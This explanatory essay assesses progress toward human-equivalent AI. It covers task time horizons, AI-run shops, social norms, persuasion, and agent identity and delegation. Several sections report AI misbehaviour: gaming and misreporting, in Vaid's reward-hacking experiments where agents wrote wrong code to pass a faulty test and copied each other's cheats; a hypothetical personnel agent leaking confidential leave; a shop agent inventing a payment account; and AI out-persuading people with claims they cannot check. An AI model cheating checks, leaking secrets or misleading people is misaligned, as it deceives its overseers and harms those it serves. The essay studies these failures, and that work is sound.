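In early 2025, the best models had horizons of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. If that continued, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

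The full title of their report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks in the previous set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR revised its set in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

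The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

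Multiplying the time a task takes people by a fixed factor doesn't make it harder for AI by a fixed amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The length of tasks that models can complete may therefore double at a steady rate even when the models' rate of improvement is changing.

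All of these horizons concern work that software can mark. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely reason is that developers can train a model on millions of automatically marked coding problems, whereas finding out whether a research direction was worth choosing may require following it for a year. However, Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap isn't fixed.

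### From half the time to most of the time

An employee who finished only half of their projects would soon lose their job, so we need to know how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed at 80% of them instead of 50%.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then p multiplied by itself n times. If longer tasks just have more steps of the same kind, the agent has the same chance of failing in every hour's worth of work. An agent that gets through h hours of work half the time gets through the next h hours half of those times, so it finishes 2h hours a quarter of the time and 3h hours an eighth of the time. In general,

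$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Setting P to 0.8 and h to 27 hours gives

$$t = 27 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{0.8} \approx 27 \times 0.322 \approx 8.7 \text{ hours}$$

For 99 per cent success, the same calculation gives a horizon of only about 23 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the estimate.

Measured 80 per cent horizons are shorter than a constant failure rate would produce. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. A constant failure rate would have given 44 minutes at 80 per cent. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, found that the ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon has been about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4, compared with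 the 0.32 that a constant failure rate implies. At a ratio of 0.2, a system with a 27-hour horizon at 50 per cent would have a horizon of about 5.4 hours at 80 per cent.

Mineault and colleagues nevertheless consider the lower ratio an improvement. With the 50 per cent point fixed, a flatter curve means more failures on short tasks but more successes on very long ones. They give a ratio of 0.04 for people. The table applies all three ratios to a 27-hour horizon, and its last two rows use curves of the shape METR fits.

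| | Ratio | Length of task at 80% success | Chance of finishing a 108-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.32 | 8.7 hours | 6% |
| Leading models since GPT-4 | 0.2 | 5.4 hours | 23% |
| People | 0.04 | 1.1 hours | 36% |

Mineault and colleagues take the flatter curves as a sign that the rate of failure falls as a task goes on, because the worker learns or recovers from mistakes. A simpler possible explanation is that failure rates differ between tasks. If an agent never recovered from mistakes and had a constant failure rate on each kind of task, with a 200-hour horizon on familiar kinds and a 5-hour horizon on unfamiliar ones, its horizon on an even mixture of the two would be about 20 hours at 50 per cent success and 3.5 hours at 80 per cent. The resulting ratio of 0.18 would come entirely from differences between tasks. Differences between the people METR timed could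 flatten the human curve in the same way. The ratio is useful for predicting how often a system will fail, but it is weak evidence about why the system fails.

Horizons on everyday work may be much shorter still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the companies. An 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from benchmark scores, was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. The comparison overstates the gap, because METR's models reach 27 hours only at 50 per cent success, but even 5.4 hours would be 27 times as long as 12 minutes. Naam also lists the objection that some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone to carry out, which would lower the internal figure. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks,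 and much worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it.

### The same task, several times over

An agent with a 50 per cent success rate might succeed half the time on every task, or it might always succeed on half of the tasks and always fail on the rest. The second kind is far easier to work with, since a manager can learn which tasks to give it.

Real agents are somewhere in between. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied on the remaining third. If the varying tasks each come out right half the time, GPT-5 and the coin-tossing agent compare as follows over three attempts at the same task:

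| | Coin-tossing agent | Agent with GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds at least once in three | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Succeeds all three times | 12.5% | 37.5% |

The middle row shows ability with retries, which is useful when failure has minor consequences and someone can recognise a good result, as with a computer-checked proof. Retrying does not help with the third of tasks that GPT-5 always fails. The bottom row shows consistency, which matters more for tasks such as paying wages every Friday.

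Consistency gets harder to maintain over longer periods. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, treat "temporal coherence", a system's ability to keep its memory, context and intentions consistent with each other, as one of five dimensions of being an agent. Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation of a vending business, tested something close to this. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that results varied widely between runs of the same model, and that every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failures and never recovered. An average profit would hide this variation, which matters to an owner with only one business, who would get the result of a single run.

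### Noticing one's own mistakes

People finish long projects partly because they catch many of their own mistakes. Monitoring one's own work and changing course when it goes wrong is a form of metacognition.

In a project with 50 steps, a worker who gets 98 per cent of steps right and never checks them will finish the whole project correctly only 36 per cent of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). A second worker makes twice as many mistakes but notices and repairs four fifths of them. Only 0.8 per cent of this worker's steps leave a lasting error, so the project comes out right 67 per cent of the time, almost twice as often as the first worker's.

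To illustrate the missing ability, Mineault and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web application for practising chess endings in which White can win in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, with a board and draggable pieces, but the positions were often illegal. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The program had loaded a chess library that could have detected this. Claude Code, an agent that could run the program and see the results, failed repeatedly without changing its approach. A novice programmer might have struggled with the board, but would probably have tested the finished application.

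Besides metacognition, Mineault and colleagues mention learning during a task, sudden insight, and returning to a problem after a break. They think models lack these abilities because the training data consists mostly of finished work. A published proof, for example, rarely includes its author's failed attempts. They propose training models on records of the process, such as people thinking aloud, their eye movements and their brain activity. Most of this data doesn't exist yet, and it is unclear whether training on it would work better than rewarding models for catching their own errors.

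Newer models may already be better at this. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two models to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for more than 13 minutes and delivered a site, while GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. OpenAI chose the example, so it shows only that Astra can do this. Epoch's models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to doubt that leading systems do it reliably.

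Outside checks can replace some of an agent's self-monitoring. Programmers have automated tests, and the Remote Labor Index improved its agents' results by adding a critic. These checks work best when somebody has foreseen what might go wrong, which is difficult in a business that deals with the public.

### An agent in charge of a shop

In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. Anthropic reported that the agent sold metal cubes at a loss, gave away discounts, and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. At one point it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, sums up the outcome as bad deals and an identity crisis. Wall Street Journal reporters later talked another AI vending machine into giving away its entire stock, according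 to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs, the safety startup that had worked on the vending machines, then had an AI agent run a whole shop. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to open a store and make a profit. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired staff. It watches the shop through security cameras.

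The store has made sales but no profit. Huxiu puts the loss at $62,000 in the first four months and blames poor judgement, including late rent payments and leave that Luna granted without thinking. At that rate, the original $100,000 would last about six and a half months. Part of the loss probably came from opening costs, which any new shop would have.

In one failure recorded in the conversation logs, Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, although the policy remained in its records. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Over several months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but never took the matter further. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. "We saw that a human boss would probably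 fire them much sooner," said Lukas Petersson, one of the founders.

Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, manages human baristas. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Then it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. By May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget.

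The errors in these businesses fall into five groups, though some belong in more than one:

| Kind of error | Examples |
|---|---|
| Losing track of its own records | Luna's attendance policy; some of Mona's repeated orders |
| Missing a deadline | Late rent; late bread orders |
| Misjudging what the business needs | Metal cubes below cost; canned tomatoes |
| Giving in to people | Free stock for reporters; unexamined leave |
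| Acting on something false | The invented payment account; the promise to deliver in person |

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context, saying that once an old order drops out of it, the agent "completely forgets" what it has bought. That plausibly explains buying the same thing twice, but not the tomatoes. Margondai and colleagues note that the breakdowns in Vending-Bench had no clear relationship to the limits of the context. More memory would probably fix some of the first group of errors, and an ordinary calendar program could prevent many of the second, but the others depend more on judgement.

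Both agents did well at setting up, where most jobs have an obvious end, such as receiving a permit. Running the shop afterwards requires many small decisions that affect each other. A manager who makes 30 a day and gets 99 per cent of them right still makes about 36 mistakes in four months. Dependability depends on which decisions go wrong as well as how many, because forgetting the rent could close the shop, while buying too many napkins costs little.

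These experiments are weaker evidence about AI in general, because nobody gave a human manager the same lease and budget for comparison, plenty of new cafés lose money, and Luna's model is older than Astra or Fable 5.2. But the café hasn't recovered. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

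### Physical work

Luna and Mona could hire people but couldn't stack a shelf or make a sandwich. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a test of such physical skills, the coffee test, in which a robot has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house. It has to find the kitchen, the coffee, and a mug, and work out how to use the coffee machine. Most adults could do this, perhaps after some searching. The house must be unfamiliar because engineers could program a robot to make coffee in one particular kitchen without giving it any general ability.

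Most definitions of AGI, like Turing's typed game, cover only intellectual abilities, so they leave such tasks out. A more practical reason for leaving them out is that they are hard to test. METR can in theory complete about a thousand software runs in a day, but a robot has to work in real time, and someone has to reset the test area, such as a kitchen, before the next attempt.

Excluding physical tasks is reasonable as long as it's explicit. Doing so also leaves out some mental work, because even guiding a hand to a mug takes perception and planning. A system that can do only the non-physical part of human work is best described as human-equivalent at non-physical tasks, with its physical abilities reported separately.

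Those abilities are far behind. According to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues cite, robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. This is less surprising given how errors compound. A robot that gets each step right about 81 per cent of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, will finish only 12 per cent of ten-step tasks. Recovery is also harder than in software, where a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, because some physical mistakes, such as breaking a mug, can't be undone.

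Training data is another likely cause. The internet holds an enormous amount of computer code but almost no record of how hard people grip fragile objects such as eggs. Mineault and colleagues argue that AI progresses fastest where data is plentiful. They reproduce a classification in which visual perception is already strong, motor coordination is partly developed, and touch is among the abilities that researchers have rarely explored.

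Robots are much more common in workplaces. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, mostly for moving and sorting goods in warehouses. Warehouses suit robots because they have marked routes and standard containers, and each robot does a narrow range of jobs. The number deployed is good evidence that robots are useful, but little evidence that they could pass the coffee test, because homes have stairs and pets, and their cupboards differ from one home to the next.

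Some household jobs also require more dependability than others. A robot that made one cup of coffee a day with a 99 per cent success rate would fail three or four times a year, and most owners would put up with that. The same rate would be unacceptable for lifting a frail person out of bed.

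## Understanding people and following social norms

Most jobs involve other people, and working with them requires at least three capacities. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want and feel. Norm competence is knowing what behavior is appropriate in a given setting, such as whether a joke is welcome in a meeting. Norm adherence is following such norms even when one would benefit from breaking them.

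Suppose a company planning layoffs has an AI agent in its personnel department. An employee called Dana is on protected leave, which the agent must keep confidential. (The case is adapted from a scenario in *SOTOPIA-TOM* by YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026.) In the group chat, a manager asks why Dana isn't on the layoff list. The agent correctly writes in its working notes that the manager suspects favouritism and would drop the matter if he knew about the leave. When asked about the rules, it correctly explains that the leave is confidential. But the company scores the agent on how quickly it closes each case, so the agent posts the reason in the chat to end the argument. This agent has theory of mind and norm competence but lacks norm adherence.

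An agent without norm competence might leak the same fact because it didn't know the rule, and telling it the rule would help. An agent with poor theory of mind might try to keep the secret but write "let's wait until Dana is back" because it didn't predict that the manager would guess the rest. Burnell and colleagues include understanding people in their faculty of social cognition, but they set aside propensities, such as norm adherence.

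### Stories and conversations

In the classic test of theory of mind, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children who say Sally will look in the basket understand that she can believe something false. Most written tests of this ability in language models also use a short story, a question and a choice of answers.

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether raising a model's scores on theory of mind tests makes it better to work with. They tried four methods of improving theory of mind, two using prompts and two using further training, on the older models GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. The methods raised scores on the written tests, but in simulated conversations with users, none significantly improved the models' help with maths, physics, coding or editing, and one cut Llama's physics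 score by 6.55 points. Counselling conversations improved slightly, but the gains were often too small for the 100 people who compared the replies to notice.

Helping with algebra may not take much theory of mind, so this is weak evidence about what models understand and better evidence about the tests. A written question lists the possible answers and makes clear that somebody's belief matters, while in a conversation the model has to pick this up without being told. Mineault and colleagues suggest that models might find that hard partly because much social interaction happens in private and leaves little trace in the training data.

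YS and colleagues test models through interaction. In each of their 160 workplace scenarios, three to five copies of a model have different roles and private facts. The agents can post to everyone or send private messages. Another model judges whether the agents shared what they should, asked the right colleague for what they needed, worked quickly and kept secrets. The overall score is the geometric mean of these four results.

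GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.62 out of 1, with an extra step in which it analysed the other agents' intentions and beliefs. It scored only 0.29 for asking questions. Across all the models, in about 80 per cent of failed inquiries the agent never asked. In the rest, it asked the wrong colleague or used the wrong channel.

Keeping notes on what the other agents knew and wanted raised GPT-4o's overall score from 0.15 to 0.40 and cut its rate of serious leaks from 9.2 to 2.7 per cent. Equally long notes about its own plans raised the score only to 0.33, so thinking about the others helped. But the notes about its own plans helped it more with asking questions, perhaps because an agent has to notice what information it lacks before it can ask. YS and colleagues didn't test people, so it's unclear how far 0.62 is from a human score.

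### Knowing what people approve of

Models do best at norm competence, at least on written tests. A typical test asks how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation and compares the answer with a group's average rating. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models came closer to the average than nearly every individual. The comparison probably favours models, since they have learned from the writing of millions of people, while a person's rating also reflects personal taste. But predicting what most people will think is a large part of norm competence.

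The average also depends on the society. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations. Suppose one society rates eating in class 80 out of 100 for acceptability and another rates it 20. A model that predicts 60 and 40 gets the average and the order right, but is too strict for the relaxed society and too permissive for the strict one.

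Models also misjudge how people react when someone breaks a norm. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that they overestimated how punitive observers would be and how readily observers would intervene. Luna, the AI shop manager, erred in the opposite direction in practice and was too lenient with a worker who kept arriving late. This is only one agent doing a different task, but it shows why a questionnaire is a poor substitute for watching what an agent does.

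Knowing how people may behave isn't quite enough for a system to work out how people want it to behave. In the dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the division. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people generally rated a division as less appropriate when a language model made it than when a person did, although they considered the same division the most appropriate in both cases.

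### A theory of appropriateness

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) try to explain where such standards come from. They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. A sanction is anything that conveys approval or disapproval, from a raised eyebrow to a fine. A behaviour is a norm when a community, by convention, approves of it or disapproves of the alternative. Some norms are explicit, such as laws, while others are hard to put into words, such as how close to stand to someone.

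The philosopher Peter Railton gives the example of Martha, who is stranded overnight in Dallas and stays with an old friend. In the morning she helps herself to food from the fridge, but it never occurs to her to read the diaries on the shelf, though she would enjoy them and probably wouldn't get caught. In Tokyo, she would hesitate even to phone a friend, because she wouldn't know how he might take it. What is appropriate depends on the situation, the relationship and the culture. These norms are partly arbitrary and can change quickly, but people usually follow them without thinking.

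If this is right, no single standard of conduct can suit a system that serves many communities. Leibo and colleagues imagine two phone apps that run on the same model, one for technical support and one for writing comedy. Someone who opens the comedy app has accepted jokes that would be out of place in technical support. A model that tries to please everyone ends up talking like a corporate customer-service representative everywhere. Leibo and colleagues would let communities customise their own systems, partly by approving or disapproving of what the systems do, within limits set by companies and governments.

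Those limits matter because norms can be harmful. Leibo and colleagues point out that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that women are still more likely than men to be given unrewarding chores at work. An agent that learned such an office's norms perfectly would keep giving the chores to women. Someone therefore has to decide which local norms a system may not learn, and this brings back part of the universal standard. Customising by app also works less well when communities overlap. Dana, her manager and the finance department all use the same personnel agent but want different things from it.

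Learning from approval has another weakness, which is that the approval may go to the wrong behaviour.

### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that directly test whether agents follow norms. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass.

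Most of the 20,111 agents used the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna, which is unrelated to the shop manager. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label saying whether the system had accepted it. The table combines results from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
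| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Some agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round of one experiment, when the record was empty, 33 per cent of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

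An accepted cheat gives an agent both permission and a working method. The labels strongly affected how many agents copied a cheat, which suggests that permission mattered. But many agents also copied cheats labelled as rejected, so the method probably mattered too. In Leibo and colleagues' terms, the agents followed precedent and approval over an explicit rule. New employees can do the same when the handbook forbids something that everyone around them gets rewarded for. Vaid didn't run the experiment on people, so nobody knows whether people would cheat less than the agents did.

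These results are a reason to test agents in groups as well as alone. If each of 16 agents has a 7 per cent chance of cheating, independently of the others, the chance that at least one cheats is

$$1 - 0.93^{16} \approx 69\%$$

If the system accepts that cheat, most of the others may copy it. Human teams also conform, but their members differ from one another, whereas copies of one model have the same weaknesses.

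In a larger experiment, Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Of agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

The habit of cheating could carry over to new work but didn't always last. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

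Warnings reduced cheating if they came early enough. One unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That fell to 12 with one warning from an honest agent and 2 with two warnings. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Language models therefore don't have to behave this way. The ranking of models may depend on the setting, though, as Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the 94 per cent figure may not apply to other work, such as personnel decisions.

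### Persuading better than people

Some social abilities cause trouble when a system has too much of them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The table shows how much further each persuader moved them than a chat about something neutral did:

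| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place.

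In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it provided. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or 12 when the researchers limited its speed and length. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up. In this setting, an AI system can therefore out-persuade a champion debater without understanding the listener any better.

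People usually resist persuasion by taking time to think and spotting false claims, which is harder when a system can make three dozen claims in a quarter of an hour. This matters even more when the system is trying to persuade its supervisor. Dana's manager, for example, might have to judge whether the personnel agent had behaved properly from the agent's own fluent defence. Limiting speed and length made the AI only as persuasive as the best human group, but a company selling something has little reason to adopt such limits.

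When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, however, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and it may be hard to get other people to spend 14 minutes in such a chat. Cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with rich ones, but matching people at persuasion may be a better goal than surpassing them.

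### Following norms and being bound by them

So far, the evidence has been about behaviour. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no behaviour, however good, can show that a language model takes part in norms. The argument draws on the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom, among others, and goes roughly like this:

1. Taking part in a norm is more than acting in line with it. Someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment, so others can challenge it, ask for reasons and hold the speaker responsible.
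2. When people use a language model, only the people do this. They judge whether its output is correct, they answer for the consequences, and the output has no standing until someone takes it up.
3. A more capable model produces more convincing output, but this doesn't make the model answerable for it.
4. A language model therefore can't become a participant in norms just by behaving better.

Fenoglio calls this criterion "positional". Voting works similarly, since a foreign resident may know more about the candidates than any citizen and still not be allowed to vote. On this view, Vaid's agents didn't break a commitment, because they had never made one. The people who set up a check that rewarded the wrong code are responsible for the result.

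The functional reply is that human equivalence concerns what a system can do. If the personnel agent reliably keeps Dana's leave private, gives reasons when challenged and changes its conduct after criticism, it does what the office needs. Vaid's agents also responded to approval and warnings, much as members of a human group do. Leibo and colleagues add that membership of a community depends partly on who recognises whom, and so on people as well as machines. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems the necessary position.

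The reply succeeds if human equivalence is a standard of ability, because an agent can do a colleague's work without having a colleague's standing. But Fenoglio's argument also raises a practical problem, because an agent with no job or reputation to lose needs some other reason to follow a norm. An employee who leaks a medical secret may lose their job and their colleagues' trust. In Vaid's audit experiment, the only sign of a penalty was a line in the record saying that the cheating teammate had been penalised, and 68 per cent of agents still cheated.

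People don't follow norms only because they fear punishment, either. Martha left the diaries alone even though she probably wouldn't have been caught. Claude Opus 5.5's consistent honesty suggests that training may be able to produce similar behavior in AI, at least on programming problems. Until it does so reliably on other tasks, employers will need outside checks on their agents.

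## Identity, authority and liability

An employer can check its own agents, but a supplier who gets an order from somebody else's agent may know nothing about how it behaves. When people deal with strangers, they mostly take for granted that the other person has a lasting identity and known authority, and that someone will answer for mistakes. Suppose a buyer named Priya phones a linen supplier on behalf of a hotel. The supplier can find her again next month, and her job gives her authority to spend the hotel's money. If she gets the order wrong, the supplier can bill the hotel and the hotel can discipline her.

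Identity, authority and liability are harder to establish for software agents than for people. Anyone who has an agent's files can copy it, so a thousand identical agents might use one name. Its owner can retrain it overnight, and it may then behave nothing like the agent that paid promptly last month. The owner can also delete it, and it never had any money of its own to pay for damage. Greater ability doesn't solve these problems. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) distinguishes autonomy as a capability from autonomy as a right. An agent could be better than a person at buying linen and still have no right to spend a dollar until someone grants it that right.

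### Which agent placed the order?

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) attaches identity to an instance, meaning one running copy of a model with its own user, history, memory and tools. This distinguishes between agents that share a model. If two hotels use the same model, for example, a fake email may have fooled one hotel's agent and never reached the other's. An agent ID would give each instance a unique identifier, like the tail number on an aircraft. It could also link an agent to any helpers it creates, which would make it harder to hide a harmful job by splitting it into innocent-looking pieces.

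An identifier alone doesn't establish who must pay for harm, so Chan and colleagues also propose identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company that the law recognises. They compare this to licence plates, which let the authorities look up a name after an accident without showing it to the public. Binding would also make it harder for one person to pose as many people. They mention someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by streaming computer-generated music through fake accounts. But whistleblowers and others sometimes need anonymity, so binding may not be appropriate for every use.

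The supplier may also want to know how the agent works, such as whether a person reviews its orders. A certificate could state this, but it is useful only if the issuer is careful. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without one. A certificate can also go out of date when the hotel retrains its agent.

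When a hotel retrains its AI agent, suppliers mainly need to know who is responsible for it. The agent can keep its ID as long as the same hotel remains responsible for it and its records have no gaps, but someone has to renew any claims about its behaviour, just as pilots have to renew their medical certificates.

### An order that goes over budget

The hotel needs 60 sets of sheets at $48 each, which comes to $2,880, and its manager gives the purchasing agent a budget of $3,000. The supplier sells the sheets in packs of four. The agent misreads the listing and orders 60 packs:

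$$60 \times 4 \times \$48 = \$11{,}520$$

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a system that could catch this mistake. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people give an app access to their calendar or log in to one website with an account from another. It uses tokens, which are small digital documents that other software can verify. The order would go like this:

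1. The manager logs in through an identity provider, such as the company that runs the hotel's email, and registers the agent there.
2. The manager signs a delegation token. It refers to the manager's ID token and the agent's, and it allows the agent to spend up to $3,000 on bed linen before the end of the month. It also says where to check whether the manager has cancelled it.
3. The agent sends its order to the supplier along with the tokens.
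4. The supplier's software checks the signatures, the expiry date and the limit. Because $11,520 is over the limit, it holds the order and asks the hotel.
5. The manager sees 240 sets of sheets on the screen and corrects the order. Both companies keep a record of what the agent asked for and what the manager approved.

Without these checks, the supplier might embroider the hotel's name on 240 sets of sheets before the manager notices. The hotel might then refuse to pay, leaving the supplier with sheets nobody else wants.

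The law of agency deals with such disputes when the buyer is a person like Priya. The hotel is the principal, the party for whom she acts. It has to honour any order for which it gave her permission, which lawyers call actual authority. It may also have to honour an order without permission if the supplier reasonably believed that she had it, which is called apparent authority. If courts applied the same principles to software, the likely results would be:

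| What happened | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|
| The limit was only in the agent's private instructions, and the hotel had paid for similar orders before | The hotel, because the agent had apparent authority |
| The supplier saw the signed $3,000 limit and filled the order anyway | The supplier, at least for the excess |
| The manager approved the larger order without reading it | The hotel, because the agent had actual authority |
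| A thief placed the order with a stolen token | The supplier, unless the hotel's own conduct made the order look genuine |

The agent makes the same mistake whether its limit is in private instructions or in a signed token, but the supplier bears the loss only if the limit is in the token, because the supplier could then have seen it.

South and colleagues warn that nobody yet knows how courts will adapt agency law to AI. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, helps a little. It recognises that automated systems can make contracts. Under the Act, if two companies agree on a procedure for catching errors and one skips it, the other may be able to escape the consequences of an error the procedure would have caught. The hotel would therefore have a better case if the supplier had agreed to check its tokens.

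Activity records can show which instance placed the order, what limit the supplier saw and whether the manager approved the change. A judge would still have to decide other questions, such as whether a supplier should have been suspicious when a 60-room hotel ordered 240 sets of sheets.

### Limits that are hard to enforce

The manager could instead tell the agent in plain English not to overspend. South and colleagues consider this too unreliable on its own, since the agent may misunderstand the instruction and an attacker may persuade it to ignore it. They suggest having a language model translate the instruction into exact rules, which the manager approves and ordinary software enforces. But people get tired of approving things, and a manager who sees 40 such requests a day may approve the 240 sets as well.

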